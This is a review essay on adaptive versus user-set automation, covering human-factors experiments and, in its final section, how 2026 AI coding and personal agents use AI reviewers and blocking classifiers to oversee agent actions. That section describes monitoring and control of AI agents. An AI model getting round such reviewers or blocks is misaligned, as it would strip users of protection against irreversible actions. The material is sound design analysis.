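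Tatasciore and colleagues' experiments come close to testing whether defaults influence people's choices, though for explanations rather than levels of automation. In the first, students had to pick a setting before each mission. In the second, they got the low setting unless they clicked for more, yet they used the high setting slightly more often. This suggests that the low default had little influence. However, the second experiment differed in several other ways, including who took part. Its default also applied afresh to each of 50 missions, giving students 50 occasions to think about it, whereas a setting on the translator's assistant could go unnoticed for a year.

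A proper test would assign new users to different starting levels of automation at random and compare their settings some months later. If the settings had converged, the starting level would hardly matter. If they still differed, designers could not defend a high starting level by pointing out that users were free to lower it.

Until someone runs such a test, there is a reason to start with a low level of automation. Users notice when an assistant asks unnecessary questions and have an incentive to raise the level, but they don't see the decisions it makes without them, so they get little prompting to lower it. Starting low has a drawback, since Lehman's participants held on to tasks that reliable automation could have finished in time, but the translator would at least know which decisions were taking up her afternoon.

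## Experiments that compare the two designs

A user who starts with a low level of automation still has to raise and lower it at the right times. If people do this badly, they might be better off with a system that changes the level for them. Only a few experiments have directly compared adaptive and adaptable automation.

The two designs are hard to compare fairly because people who control the automation usually get a different amount of it, at different times, from people whose system decides. If the people in control perform worse, the cause could be the amount of help, its timing or the effort of deciding. Yoked controls, who get another participant's schedule of changes, help separate these explanations.

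### The effort of asking for help

Bailey and colleagues used yoked controls in two experiments with 40 students each, and analysed the results of 36 from each. Much as a pilot does, the students handled several tasks at once. They tracked a target with a joystick, held two fuel tanks at 2,500 gallons by switching eight pumps on and off, and watched four gauges for faults that an automatic system had failed to correct. They worked for three 15-minute periods. To measure awareness, the researchers blanked the screen after each period and asked the students to recall the readings on five other displays.

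In the second experiment, half the students could hand the joystick task over to automation by pressing the space bar. Each of the others got automation whenever a partner in the first group had asked for it. The students with the space bar rated their workload at 73.5 out of 100 on average, compared with 60.5 for the others. They also managed the fuel worse, with an average error score of 182.8 compared with 127.7. The groups did not differ significantly in tracking, fault detection or awareness.

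Both groups got the same automation at the same times, so the most likely cause of the difference is that one group had to ask for it. Bailey and colleagues argue that the students with the space bar had the extra job of continually judging their own performance and deciding whether they needed help.

But each press turned the automation on for only 10 seconds, after which the student had to take the joystick again. The researchers chose this duration because it was the average in their first experiment, where the system switched the automation on and off. Most students had the automation on for only about 7% of the time, or roughly 19 presses in 45 minutes, although a few had it on for up to 40%. Bailey and colleagues acknowledge that a longer period, or letting students choose the length, might have worked better. The experiment is good evidence that asking for help ten seconds at a time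 is tiring, but a switch that stays where the user leaves it could take much less effort.

Students who pressed the bar more often tracked less accurately and reported more workload. The researchers suggest that pressing distracted them. It is at least as likely that poor tracking led to more pressing, because students had been told to press when they felt their tracking slipping.

Control over one task did not make the students more watchful about another. When the automatic system missed 35% of the gauge faults, they caught 91% of those it missed, compared with 80% when it missed only 10%.

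The first experiment tested adaptive automation in which, for half the students, the engagement index calculated from their own brain waves determined when the tracking was automated. Their controls got the same schedule of switches. The groups did not differ significantly in tracking, fuel management, fault detection or workload, so matching the switches to a student's own brain activity seems to have made little difference to the work.

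Adaptive switching may have helped some students stay aware. Before the experiment, everyone filled in a questionnaire on attitudes that can lead to complacency about automation. Among students prone to complacency, those whose own brain waves controlled the switching recalled more gauge readings than those on someone else's schedule. However, each of these subgroups had only about nine people. In the follow-up tests that Bailey and colleagues report, complacency-prone students on someone else's schedule did significantly worse than the less complacent students. The tests don't show a significant difference between the two complacency-prone groups, which is the comparison needed to tell whether adaptive switching helped them. Recalling a gauge reading also shows only that someone saw it, not that they understood what it meant.

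The researchers compared the brain-triggered group from the first experiment with the space-bar group from the second. Only workload differed significantly, at 58.6 for the brain-triggered group and 73.5 for the space-bar group. The researchers had not randomly assigned students to the two experiments, so the groups might have differed from the start. The similarity of the control groups' workload ratings (63.3 and 60.5) is evidence against this. The control groups also help to rule out fatigue from doing more of the tracking by hand as the reason for the space-bar group's higher rating, because that group's controls tracked by hand for just as long and found the session much less demanding.

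### When the system's timing is poor

Adaptive automation does not always reduce workload. In 2012, researchers trained 36 people for three hours on a simulated industrial process, then tested them for four hours, partly in quiet and partly in noise. One group set the level of automation themselves. For a second group, the system changed the level in response to events, and for a third, it changed the level in response to the person's performance.

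None of the three groups did clearly better than the others. The people with adaptable automation managed the process more actively and felt more confident than those in either adaptive group. The adaptive group whose system reacted to their performance reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety than both other groups. In this experiment, then, choosing the level of automation themselves did not greatly burden people.

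Melman, Weijerman and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Should Steering Settings be Changed by the Driver or by the Vehicle* that this may be because the performance trigger was not sensitive enough and so seldom changed anything. They also cite an experiment in which people found an adaptive system's criteria confusing or inappropriate. These people reported more workload with it, and liked it less, than when they set the level of automation themselves. But when they set it themselves, they often chose the highest level, which left them little to do. A low workload rating can therefore mean that someone has stopped taking part, which designers adopted adaptive automation partly to prevent.

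In a 2012 experiment, Kidwell, Calhoun, Ruff and Parasuraman had the same people supervise simulated drones under both designs. In the adaptive trials, the system used people's performance to adjust how much help they got with analysing images. In the adaptable trials, people could change the level of help themselves at any time in an on-screen window. Ruff and Calhoun report that people were slightly better at a separate task of noticing changes when they controlled the level, but took slightly longer to analyse the images. According to *Maybe adaptive (not adaptable) automation in production* (Berretta, Tausch and Glogowski, 2025), Kidwell's team concluded that adaptable automation can raise both people's confidence and their workload.

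Ruff and Calhoun think that delegating may keep people alert, while the time it takes slows them down on other tasks. Both effects were small. The experiment had no yoked controls, so if people chose a different amount of help than the system would have given them, that difference alone might have changed how much attention they had left for other tasks. The adaptive system may also have been a weak comparison, because a similar one did not perform significantly better than a timer when Ruff and colleagues tested it.

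Personality seemed to influence which level people chose. Highly extraverted people picked the highest level, at which the software acted unless they vetoed it, while less extraverted people picked the middle level, at which it waited for their consent. Ruff and Calhoun call the correlation very strong. Extraversion has no obvious connection with how much help a person needs to analyse a picture, so people may choose a level that suits their temperament rather than the task.

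### When the system knows the right moment

Adaptive automation did better in an experiment where the researchers knew in advance when a change would be useful. Melman and colleagues varied how sharply a simulated car turned in response to the steering wheel. Sensitive steering makes tight bends easier but a steady line on a straight road harder to hold. Twenty-four people aged 22 to 30 drove the same route in four versions of the car. Two had a fixed setting, one switched settings by itself, and one let the driver switch using buttons on the steering wheel.

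The automatic car switched at three points the researchers had chosen, one 100 metres before the first bend. In the car with buttons, an arrow on the dashboard recommended a change at the same points, but drivers could ignore it. All the cars drove at a constant 100 kilometres per hour.

In the bends, people kept to their lane better and reported less effort when the car did the switching than when they switched with buttons. Effort while overtaking and overall workload did not differ significantly between the two designs. Melman and colleagues think that drivers with buttons had to put effort into deciding when to switch, and that some were in the wrong setting part of the time. About five were slow to change back after overtaking, and one drove all the bends with the less sensitive steering. Others hardly needed the advice to switch, and about ten switched before the arrow for the bends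 appeared.

Not all drivers preferred the automatic car, despite its better results. When the researchers asked them to choose, 13 preferred to switch for themselves and 11 preferred to leave it to the car. Twelve drivers ranked the automatic car first of the four, but 10 ranked it third or last. Only four ranked the car with buttons that low. Some drivers may have disliked not knowing when the steering would change, or not having a say in it. The buttons also let people who liked one setting keep it for as long as they wanted.

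This is close to the best case for adaptive automation, because a bend in the road doesn't move and most people need similar steering to get round it. An AI assistant has no comparable information about when its user will want help. The translator may want to handle a difficult client herself this month and hand the same client over next month, for reasons that don't appear in her email.

Berretta and colleagues compared the designs in a physical workplace. They analysed data from 27 people who each built four gearboxes with a robot arm, which held parts, positioned them and inserted screws. For 10 people, the robot always moved at 65% of its top speed. For another 11, it started at that speed, but they could switch to 30% or 100% with buttons. For the remaining six, a camera measured how close the person's head and hands were to the robot. It ran at full speed if they were more than 75 centimetres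 away, slowed down as they came closer, and stopped at 25 centimetres.

The robot took an average of 320 seconds per gearbox when it set its own speed, 381 when workers set it with buttons, and 446 at the fixed speed. People with the adaptive robot also reported the most flow, or feeling absorbed in a task and in control of it. Their average was 8.5 on a scale from 1 to 11, compared with 6.9 for people with buttons and 4.7 for those with the fixed robot. People with buttons found the task the most demanding, at 2.5 out of 7 compared with 1.8 for the adaptive robot, though neither figure is high. They also reported the most autonomy, at 2.5 out of 5, compared with 2.2 for the adaptive robot and 1.2 for the fixed one.

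Most of the statistically significant differences were between the fixed robot and a robot whose speed could change. Between the two changeable robots, only the difference in time was clearly significant, and it has little bearing on who should be in control. Berretta and colleagues call the comparison with the fixed robot somewhat "unfair" because that robot could not speed up. In the last round, the fixed robot took 439 seconds on average. If the time depended only on the robot's speed, running at 100% instead of 65% would have cut it to about 285 seconds, and the adaptive robot averaged 286. The adaptive robot's advantage may be little more than usually moving faster. Workers with buttons could have had much the same speed by pressing one at the start, but they changed the speed only about once on average.

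People with the adaptive robot felt almost as much autonomy as those with buttons, perhaps because they had learned how it behaved and controlled it by moving closer or further away. If so, an adaptive system can leave people with a good deal of control, provided its rule is simple enough to learn. The translator could not control an assistant this way if it raised its own level of automation after some unknown number of approvals.

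In both experiments, a setting changed but the division of work stayed the same. The driver steered throughout, and the robot did the same steps at every speed. The results show how people cope with adjusting a machine while they work, but not whether they lose touch with a job when they hand it over.

### Menus that rearrange themselves

Designers of ordinary software have had the same argument about menus. Findlater and McGrenere tested 27 students on three kinds of menu in *A Comparison of Static, Adaptive, and Adaptable Menus* (2004). Each menu had a section at the top with room for four items. In the static menu, this section held the four items the student would need most often. In the adaptive menu, the software kept updating it with items the student had used recently or frequently. In the adaptable menu, it stayed empty until the student added items.

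The students chose 200 menu items in a sequence taken from an office assistant's real work, had a short break and then repeated the sequence. During the break they could arrange the adaptable menu. The second round took 307 seconds on average with the static menu, 319 with the adaptable one and 332 with the adaptive one. The static menu was faster than the adaptive one whatever order the students tried them in, although its designers had the unfair advantage of knowing what the students would choose.

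Students were faster with the adaptable menu than with the adaptive one only if they had already used another kind of menu. Five students arranged their menus to little effect or not at all, and four of them had started with the adaptable menu. Findlater and McGrenere think these students had not seen why arranging the menu was worth the trouble, though moving an item took one click. The other 22 students did arrange their menus and took 301 seconds, practically the same as with the ideal static menu.

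So most people could set up their own software well once they had seen a useful arrangement. The translator chose her assistant's settings on the day she installed it, before she had used it, like the students who started with the adaptable menu.

Arranging the menus took 142 seconds on average, which the results do not include. The adaptable menu saved about 13 seconds per 200 choices compared with the adaptive one. The office assistant made that many choices in about four weeks, so she would have needed about ten months to make up the time spent arranging the menus. Still, 15 of the 27 students liked the adaptable menu best, while 8 preferred the adaptive one and 4 the static one. Sixteen believed they had been most efficient with the adaptable menu, although the static one was at least as fast.

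People often complain that adaptive menus are unpredictable. In *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces* (2008), Gajos, Everitt and colleagues tested how much this matters by asking 23 people to find buttons in a modified version of Microsoft Word. An extra toolbar showed eight buttons and included the right one either 50% or 70% of the time. Its contents either followed a simple rule, showing the buttons the person had used most recently, or changed at random.

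People finished a set of tasks in 177 seconds with the more accurate toolbar and 197 seconds with the less accurate one. When the toolbar showed the button they needed, they used it 86% of the time with the more accurate version and 71% with the other. Predictability had no significant effect on speed or use, but it raised people's average rating of how in control they felt from 3.7 to 4.7 out of 7. People found a random toolbar that was right 70% of the time more useful and less frustrating than a predictable one that was right half the time.

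This is a fair point in favour of adaptive software that people don't understand, as long as its mistakes do little harm. Someone who can't find a button on the toolbar can look in the usual place and lose only a second or so. If an AI assistant wrongly guesses that the translator wants it to accept jobs for her, she may have to break a contract. She might well accept an assistant that guesses correctly less often in exchange for knowing what it will do.

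### Calhoun's case and a reply

Gloria Calhoun, who had worked on the Air Force's drone experiments, argued for adaptable automation in a 2022 review. As Berretta and colleagues summarise it, she wanted people to keep authority over increasingly autonomous systems because of concerns about transparency, trust and accountability. She also warned that if a system changes by itself in ways that seem unreasonable or surprising, people may reject it or lose track of what is happening.

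Calhoun found about ten times as many publications on adaptive automation as on adaptable automation. An older review that Melman and colleagues quote concluded that adaptive systems had well-documented benefits and adaptable systems did not. Adaptable systems may lack documented benefits because researchers have hardly studied them, rather than because the design is worse. Calhoun wanted researchers to test adaptable automation with interfaces that let people change the level of automation quickly. The space-bar experiment was far from such a test because people had to repeat their request every ten seconds.

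Berretta and colleagues argue that adaptable automation breaks people's concentration because they must keep pausing briefly to check whether the setting is still right, whereas an adaptive system spares them these interruptions. This idea fits the workload ratings in the space-bar experiment but fits their own results less well. Workers who could change the robot's speed with buttons rarely did, and the extra demands seemed to shrink over the four rounds, so people may find the control distracting mainly while they are new to it. Berretta and colleagues see a tentative advantage for adaptive automation on measures such as flow, but no consistent case for either design.

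The two sides are partly talking about different things. Calhoun is concerned with who should have authority over a machine and answer for what it does, which neither flow ratings nor assembly times can settle. Berretta and colleagues are concerned with what it is like to work beside one. Someone building a gearbox has little reason to think about the robot's speed, so it makes sense to let the robot control it. Applying the same argument to an assistant's authority over a person's affairs would be riskier. The translator would be less distracted if she never had to think about how much she had handed over to the assistant, but she would also be less likely to know how much that was.

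### A meta-analysis that cannot rank them

The largest collection of evidence comes from Johnson (2025), who combined 35 studies in *Teaming With Technology*. With changeable automation, people performed better by about 0.35 standard deviations and reported less workload by about 0.50 than with fixed automation or none. Safety-related measures, such as noticing critical events and recovering from failures, improved by about 0.30. These comparisons do not show whether adaptive or adaptable automation works better.

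But the analysis includes both systems in which the user changes the level and systems that change it themselves. Its figures compare changeable automation with the alternatives, but don't show which kind of changeable automation is better. On that question, Johnson recommends systems that can act on their own but let people override them quickly. She also ranks the triggers, putting those based on the person's state first and those based on performance last. She gives no separate figures for any of these groups.

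Readers also have reason to be cautious about the figures Johnson does give. She reports only rounded values, and the margins of error for performance, safety and workload are all ±0.25, which would be a strange coincidence for three separate outcomes. The reference list has only 22 entries, including books and theoretical papers, so readers can't tell which 35 studies went into the analysis. The list omits two studies she cites on workload and gives the title of Endsley and Kaber's 1999 paper to a 2004 article. She also says the performance result of the 2012 industrial-process experiment came from a low-stress setting, although that experiment tested people in noise as well as quiet.

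The general conclusion may still be right, since drivers in the steering experiment also did better with either car whose setting could change than with a car fixed at the wrong setting. But the size of the benefit is uncertain, and the analysis gives no reason to choose one design over the other.

### The comparisons side by side

| Experiment | Participants | Better with adaptive control | Better with adaptable control |
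|---|---|---|---|
| Bailey and colleagues, simulated flying | 18 and 18 students, from separate experiments | Workload | No significant advantage |
| Industrial process, 2012 | 36 people in three groups | No clear advantage | Confidence and active management; less strain than with a performance trigger |
| Drone supervision, 2012, described by Ruff and Calhoun | The same people under both | Speed on images (slightly) | Noticing changes (slightly) |
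| Melman and colleagues, steering | The same 24 drivers | Lane-keeping and effort in bends | 13 of 24 preferred it |
| Berretta and colleagues, gearbox assembly | 6 and 11 people | Assembly time | No significant advantage |
| Findlater and McGrenere, menus | The same 27 students | No significant advantage | Speed, unless students used it first |

Neither design is better overall. Adaptive control had its clearest success where the researchers could tell in advance what people would need, as on a road with known bends. It did less well where the system had to estimate those needs from people's performance or recent choices. This pattern is plausible, but six experiments with such different tasks can't establish it.

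Having to choose the level of automation seems most likely to hurt people who are doing several things at once and have to choose often. The translator is not in that position. Many people still want the choice, but their preference is weak evidence that it helps them. Students misjudged which menu made them fastest, and participants in Tatasciore and colleagues' experiments were no better at judging advice when they could choose how much explanation to see.

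The experiments had groups of 6 to 18 people and could easily miss a moderate difference, so a result of "no significant difference" does not mean that the designs are equally good. The sessions lasted a few hours at most, and none of the comparisons tested what people could still do after months with either design, so they can't show which one better protects a person's skills.

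## Designs in which system and person share the decision

Changing the level of automation involves noticing that a change would help and deciding whether to make it. The experiments that compare adaptive with adaptable automation mostly give both jobs to either the system or the person, but a designer can also split them. Software might notice that the translator has had a crowded month and offer to take over her invoices, leaving the decision to her. This is a form of shared initiative, in which both the system and the person can propose or make changes.

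### From free choice to mandate

The table shows five ways the translator's assistant could come to handle her invoices. They resemble Miller's grades of authority, applied to the choice of automation level.

| Step | What happens | Who has to notice that a change would help | What can surprise her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | She changes the setting unprompted | She does | Little at the time, though she may later forget what she chose |
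| Question | The assistant asks how much of the invoicing it should do | The system picks the moment, and she works out what she needs | The interruption |
| Consent | It proposes to send the invoices itself and waits for a yes | The system | Unsent invoices, if she forgot to answer |
| Veto | It will start on Monday unless she objects | The system, though she has to notice the message | The change, if she missed the message |
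| Report | It starts, then tells her | The system | The change, until she reads the report |

A mandate goes further than the last step in the table because the person can't reverse it. With each step down the table, the person has less to notice before a change and must find out more afterwards.

Letting people choose when to use automation can fail just when they need help. Toshiyuki Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation: Sharing and Trading of Control*, cites a 1993 experiment in which tired people were less likely to switch automation on, even when they were supposed to. In a 1994 experiment he also cites, letting people control the switch seemed less useful when their workload could change abruptly.

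A right to take back control does little for someone who can't use it. In 1994, an Airbus pilot approaching Nagoya accidentally set the autopilot to break off the landing. The aircraft began to climb, but he decided to land anyway and pushed the nose down. He knew which mode the autopilot was in but did not follow the right procedure to cancel it. The autopilot countered his push as it would a disturbance, he pushed harder, and the aircraft crashed.

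Inagaki also describes a computer simulation of a burst tube in a nuclear plant, which compared consent, veto and report for the steps of an emergency procedure. Veto gave the shortest expected time, while acting first and reporting afterwards gave the lowest workload, so the best of the three may depend on what the designer wants to minimise. But the operators were also simulated, so the results can't show whether real operators would have used their veto well.

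*Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that switches between three modes. In the first, it only monitors and informs. In the second, it recommends taking over a task and waits for the controller's approval. In the third, it takes over the task, notifies the controller and allows a short time for a veto. The assistant chooses the mode based on the traffic, the number of pending tasks and an estimate of the controller's mental state. If that estimate is missing or unreliable, it is not allowed to use the third mode.

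In the design by Veyrié and colleagues, the assistant may take over only tasks that have limited consequences and that the air traffic controller can interrupt and reverse. It could suggest that an aircraft change speed to smooth the flow of traffic, but not to keep two aircraft apart, even though the instruction to the pilot might be the same. Veyrié and colleagues do not test whether the design improves performance. Their rule would be useful for the translator, whose assistant can easily withdraw a draft but not an accepted contract.

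### Prompting people to choose

A system can prompt the person to choose the level of automation, which leaves the choice with them but makes it harder to forget. In a 2011 experiment, researchers trained 60 people for four hours on a simulated industrial process and tested them for another four, partly in quiet and partly in noise. One group could choose the level of automation freely, a second was prompted to choose, and a third had to choose.

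All three arrangements reduced the harmful effects of noise, partly because people chose higher levels of automation in noise. The group that had to choose did marginally better than the others, so forcing a choice seems to have done no harm. But the advantage was too small to show that designers should interrupt people regularly.

The answers a system gets depend on when it asks. If people raise the level of automation under strain, an assistant that asks the translator only in her busiest weeks will tend to get requests for more of it. It would have to ask again in a quiet week to find out whether she wants the work back. People may also stop taking prompts seriously over time. The translator already approves letters without reading them, and might answer a monthly question about her settings the same way.

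### Suggestions compared with mandates

In *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* (Clamann, 2003), a master's thesis at North Carolina State University, 40 novices did a simulated air traffic control task while watching a gauge. Their performance on the gauge determined when the computer called for a change in the main task. The computer suggested the change in one trial and imposed it in the other. Each person had automation for one of the four functions, from acquiring information to acting, except for a control group, which had none.

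Clamann expected that, for analysis and decisions, it would work better for the computer to impose automation than to suggest it, because considering a suggestion would add to already demanding mental work. The results did not support this. While the automation was on, people did better if the computer had suggested it than if it had imposed it, and there was no sign that this depended on which function was automated. They also did better with automated information gathering than with automated decisions.

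With 40 people spread over five groups, the experiment could easily have missed a difference between functions. The advantage of suggestions may also have come from people turning down those that arrived at a bad moment, which left the automated periods at convenient times. That would still be a benefit of asking, but it would be little evidence about whether having a choice makes people work better.

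*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, by Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, reports a more detailed comparison from the US Army aeromedical laboratory. Twenty-four aviators, who had flown about 2,600 hours on average, did four tasks at once in a simple simulator: they put out warning lights, retuned a radio on instruction, kept a moving circle on a target and balanced two fuel tanks.

A computer model estimated the pilot's workload from the tasks in progress, and the system tried to keep that estimate between two limits by choosing tasks to automate or give back. When handoffs were voluntary, a switch changed colour to suggest one, and the pilot decided whether to make it. When handoffs were forced, the system made them and the pilot could not undo them.

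The researchers tested each method with two displays. The "transparent" one showed the estimated workload and the limits, while the "opaque" one showed only the switches. Every pilot used each of the four combinations for ten minutes.

| Average result | Voluntary, opaque | Voluntary, transparent | Forced, opaque | Forced, transparent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on current details (0 to 1) | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
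| Questions on understanding (0 to 1) | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Questions on what comes next (0 to 1) | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| Workload rating out of 100 | 61.8 | 59.9 | 61.1 | 62.2 |
| Radio task score | 61.7 | 76.7 | 47.7 | 40.8 |
| Share of looking time on the fuel task while automated | 12.4% | 13.6% | 18.0% | 33.3% |

The clearest result is that pilots understood more when they had agreed to the handoffs. But one question was about which tasks the automation had done during the previous round, and a pilot who has just pressed the switch has an advantage in answering it. Knowing who is doing what is valuable, and the translator often doesn't know it, but it is narrower than understanding the state of the fuel tanks. On questions about current details, such as which lights were on, pilots did slightly worse when they had agreed to the handoffs.

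Deciding did not noticeably add to the pilots' workload. In the laboratory's earlier review, *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* (2024), Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues had warned that setting the level of automation gives overtaxed pilots one more thing to do. Bailey and colleagues' students found it tiring to request help by pressing the space bar, but they had to judge for themselves when they needed it, while the pilots only had to answer a suggestion. Noticing the need for help may therefore be what tires people, rather than making the decision, which would favour the consent step. This is only a plausible reading, because the two experiments differ in many other ways.

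Vogl and colleagues conclude that voluntary handoffs increased trust. Their main evidence is that pilots spent less time watching automated tasks, particularly the fuel task, when handoffs were voluntary. However, the pilots' answers to a trust questionnaire hardly differed. The automation was also set to score only about 80% on most tasks, so looking away from it could equally be complacency.

The conclusions about displays are harder to accept because the study's averages mostly contradict them. Vogl and colleagues recommend opaque displays in demanding conditions because, they say, transparent ones raised workload and reduced awareness. But with the transparent display, pilots scored higher on multitasking and monitoring the lights, and did much better on questions about what would come next. Only understanding was lower, mainly with forced handoffs. The transparent display also let pilots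 adjust the system's rules to some extent, so the displays differed in more than the information they gave.

The study gives fairly good evidence for asking pilots before changing the level, but little for hiding the reasons from them. It had no condition in which pilots changed the level without a suggestion or could veto a change, so it compares only two points on the scale. The model also had an advantage over real systems because it had access to the script and could predict the workload five seconds ahead.

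### When there is no time to ask

Inagaki argues that it is sometimes unsafe for a human to have final authority over automation, though many designers hold that a human always must. Inagaki's example is an engine that fails while an aircraft is accelerating for take-off. The pilot should stop if the aircraft is below a critical speed called V1, but above that speed should take off and then make an emergency landing, because the aircraft may no longer be able to stop on the runway.

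The rule is simple, but the pilot has only one or two seconds to recognise the alert, work out what has happened, decide and pull back the throttles. The alert may be false, a burst tyre or a bird strike can feel like an engine failure, and the pilot may hesitate. Inagaki built a probability model of these errors and compared the expected loss when the pilot makes the final decision with the expected loss when the computer does.

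When an engine seems to fail during takeoff, neither the pilot nor the computer should always be the one to decide whether to abort. Far below V1, the highest speed at which the crew can still safely begin to abort, the pilot should decide. Very close to V1, the computer should decide if the pilot might hesitate over whether the engine has really failed. In between, who should decide depends on the circumstances.

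An alternative is to give the pilot better information. The warning "Engine failure" means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, so the pilot has to interpret it at a critical moment. Inagaki suggested displaying "Go" or "Abort" instead. In experiments he ran with Takae and Moray, decisions were less accurate with better displays alone than when authority could pass between the person and the computer.

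Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, use a simpler model to show where the machine's advantage comes from. A car ahead brakes sharply and the driver does nothing. The computer can sound a warning or apply the brakes. The chance of preventing an accident is then:

with a warning = P(computer recognises the danger) × P(computer recognises that the driver is not braking) × P(driver responds to the warning)

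with automatic braking = P(computer recognises the danger) × P(computer recognises that the driver is not braking)

Suppose the computer detects 95% of dangers and always registers whether the driver is braking. If drivers respond to 80% of warnings, warnings prevent 76% of accidents and automatic braking prevents 95%, with the whole difference due to drivers who don't respond.

The computer will also sometimes detect danger where there is none, equally often in both designs. A false warning is a nuisance and may lead drivers to distrust the system, but braking for no reason may cause a rear-end crash. The computer could reduce false alarms by waiting for more information, but drivers would then have less time to react to a warning.

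A system can also do more than warn a person without taking over. If a driver starts to change lanes in front of a faster car, the system could block the steering completely, or it could make the wheel stiffer so that the driver has to push harder to continue. With the stiffer wheel, the driver still makes the final decision.

### When there are hours or days

The computer in the car has to trade accuracy against the driver's time to react, but an assistant usually doesn't. If a client's offer stands until Friday, for example, the assistant can collect more information on Monday and still leave the translator four days to answer.

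Suppose that over a few years the assistant finds 100 job offers it thinks she should accept, and is right about 90 of them. If it accepts them all without asking, she gets 10 jobs she didn't want. If it asks first and she answers in time 70% of the time, she avoids the unwanted jobs but loses 27 good ones. If she answers in time 98% of the time, she loses about two. If an unwanted job is as bad as a lost one, accepting without asking is better when she answers 70% of the time, but clearly worse when she answers 98% of the time.

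This assumes that she reads what she approves. If she says yes to everything, she gets nearly all the unwanted jobs and still loses the offers she answers too late. Asking her then gives her almost no protection, and the assistant effectively has as much authority as if it didn't ask. Giving her more time lets her consider each offer but doesn't ensure that she will.

Even a long deadline only postpones the decision. If she hasn't answered by Friday afternoon, the assistant must either accept the offer or let it lapse. This is the take-off problem again, and the better choice depends on which mistake would do more harm. Accepting a book translation could bind her for six months, so the assistant should probably let the offer lapse. If someone starts using her stolen card while she is on a long flight, the assistant should probably freeze the card, because waiting could be expensive and she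 can unfreeze it when she lands.

Even in such emergencies, Inagaki's argument justifies giving the machine authority over only one act for a short time, not letting it permanently raise its own level of automation. The assistant may need to freeze the card within minutes, but she can decide later, when she has time to think, whether it should handle all her banking from now on.

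## Who sets the level in today's AI assistants

Companies that sell AI agents have to decide who sets the level of automation by default, and some changed that default during 2026. In February, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, still asked users to approve each action by default. Since 14 August, new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans have started in a mode in which other software decides which actions to allow. Most of the evidence on such agents comes from programmers, who were the first to use them on a large scale.

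### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts agents by what they leave for the user to do. The last column applies the paper's five user roles to an invoice the translator has to send to a museum.

| Role | Division of work | The museum's invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user plans and directs, and the agent helps on request | She writes it and asks the agent to check the total |
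| Collaborator | Both plan and work, and the user can take over any part | The agent fills in the hours while she works out the fee |
| Consultant | The agent plans and works, but asks for the user's knowledge and preferences | It prepares the invoice and asks which rate she agreed |
| Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential | It prepares the invoice and asks before sending it |
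| Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can read its log or shut it off | It sends the invoice, and she can look it up later |

Sheridan and Verplank's ladder describes what a machine may do with one decision, while these roles describe a whole piece of work, so approval ranks higher on the new scale. On the old ladder, a machine that waits for approval is at level 5 of 10, because the person approves each suggestion. The approver is the fourth of five roles, because the agent settles most things itself and decides which are important enough to mention. The top of the new scale leaves the person more control than the top of the old one, since an observer can still switch the agent off.

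Users may lose the most control when they move from the second role, collaborator, to the third, consultant. A collaborator can take over the agent's work at any time, but a consultant may only be able to comment, pause the agent and request changes. The assistant would still ask for the translator's views all day, so she might not notice that she could no longer take over the work.

Feng and colleagues argue that the developer should choose the level deliberately, and that it need not rise with the agent's abilities. A developer can require even a very capable agent to consult its user before every step. They propose that an outside body issue "autonomy certificates" confirming the highest level at which an agent operates. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) has already adopted the five roles to grade the risk of agents that companies build for themselves. Like Liu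 and Xu's risk scale, a certificate would not cover how much a user hands over in total.

### Who can change the settings

The five roles describe an arrangement but not who may change it, and products differ a good deal on this. Until April 2026, OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, offered users two modes. In the default mode, Codex worked freely inside a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer, and asked before doing anything outside it. In Full Access mode, it didn't have to ask. Only the user could switch modes, so this was adaptable automation.

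*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that constant approval requests annoyed people so much that they switched to Full Access, where the environment enforced no rules. A cautious default can therefore leave people with less protection than a more permissive one. OpenAI added a third mode, Auto-review, in which a second AI agent answers the requests. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions within OpenAI, 720 required going outside the sandbox, and users in the default mode would have faced a request for each. The second agent approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

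Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes software that checks each of Claude Code's actions and blocks those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Because the system lowers its own level of automation, this is adaptive automation with a critical-event trigger. Like most such triggers, this one does not depend on how closely the user is following.

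In both products the user still chooses the mode, but within that mode software decides when to tell the user anything. The translator would have authority over the general arrangement but very little over individual cases.

The August change of default fits neither of the classic designs, because the developer raised the level for people who were already using the product, rather than the user raising it or the system doing so in response to a trigger. Anyone who had pinned a default kept it, and some people with other settings could expect to be asked once whether they wanted to switch. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps on those plans. A company that updates its software every week keeps some of the invocation authority for as long as people use the software, whereas human factors definitions are based on the assumption that the designer's role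 ends once the machine is in use.

The change is also a rough substitute for a randomised test of starting levels, because people who signed up just before 14 August started with a different default from those who signed up just after. New models and features would have affected both groups at the same time, so a lasting gap between their settings would be hard to explain except by the default.

### Personal agents

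OpenAI's Dots, launched in September 2026, are closer to the translator's assistant. A dot keeps working between conversations, using the apps its owner has connected. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, users choose what it may do on its own and can pause it at any time. They can also write rules for it. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a separate check before a dot acts.

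Dots also look for things to do. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a dot that notices a recently bought television is now $300 cheaper, reads the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the owner approves. In the terms of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, the dot acquires and analyses the information unasked, and the owner decides whether it acts. The owner never has to notice that help would be useful, which seems to be the tiring part, but she sees only the opportunities the dot picks out.

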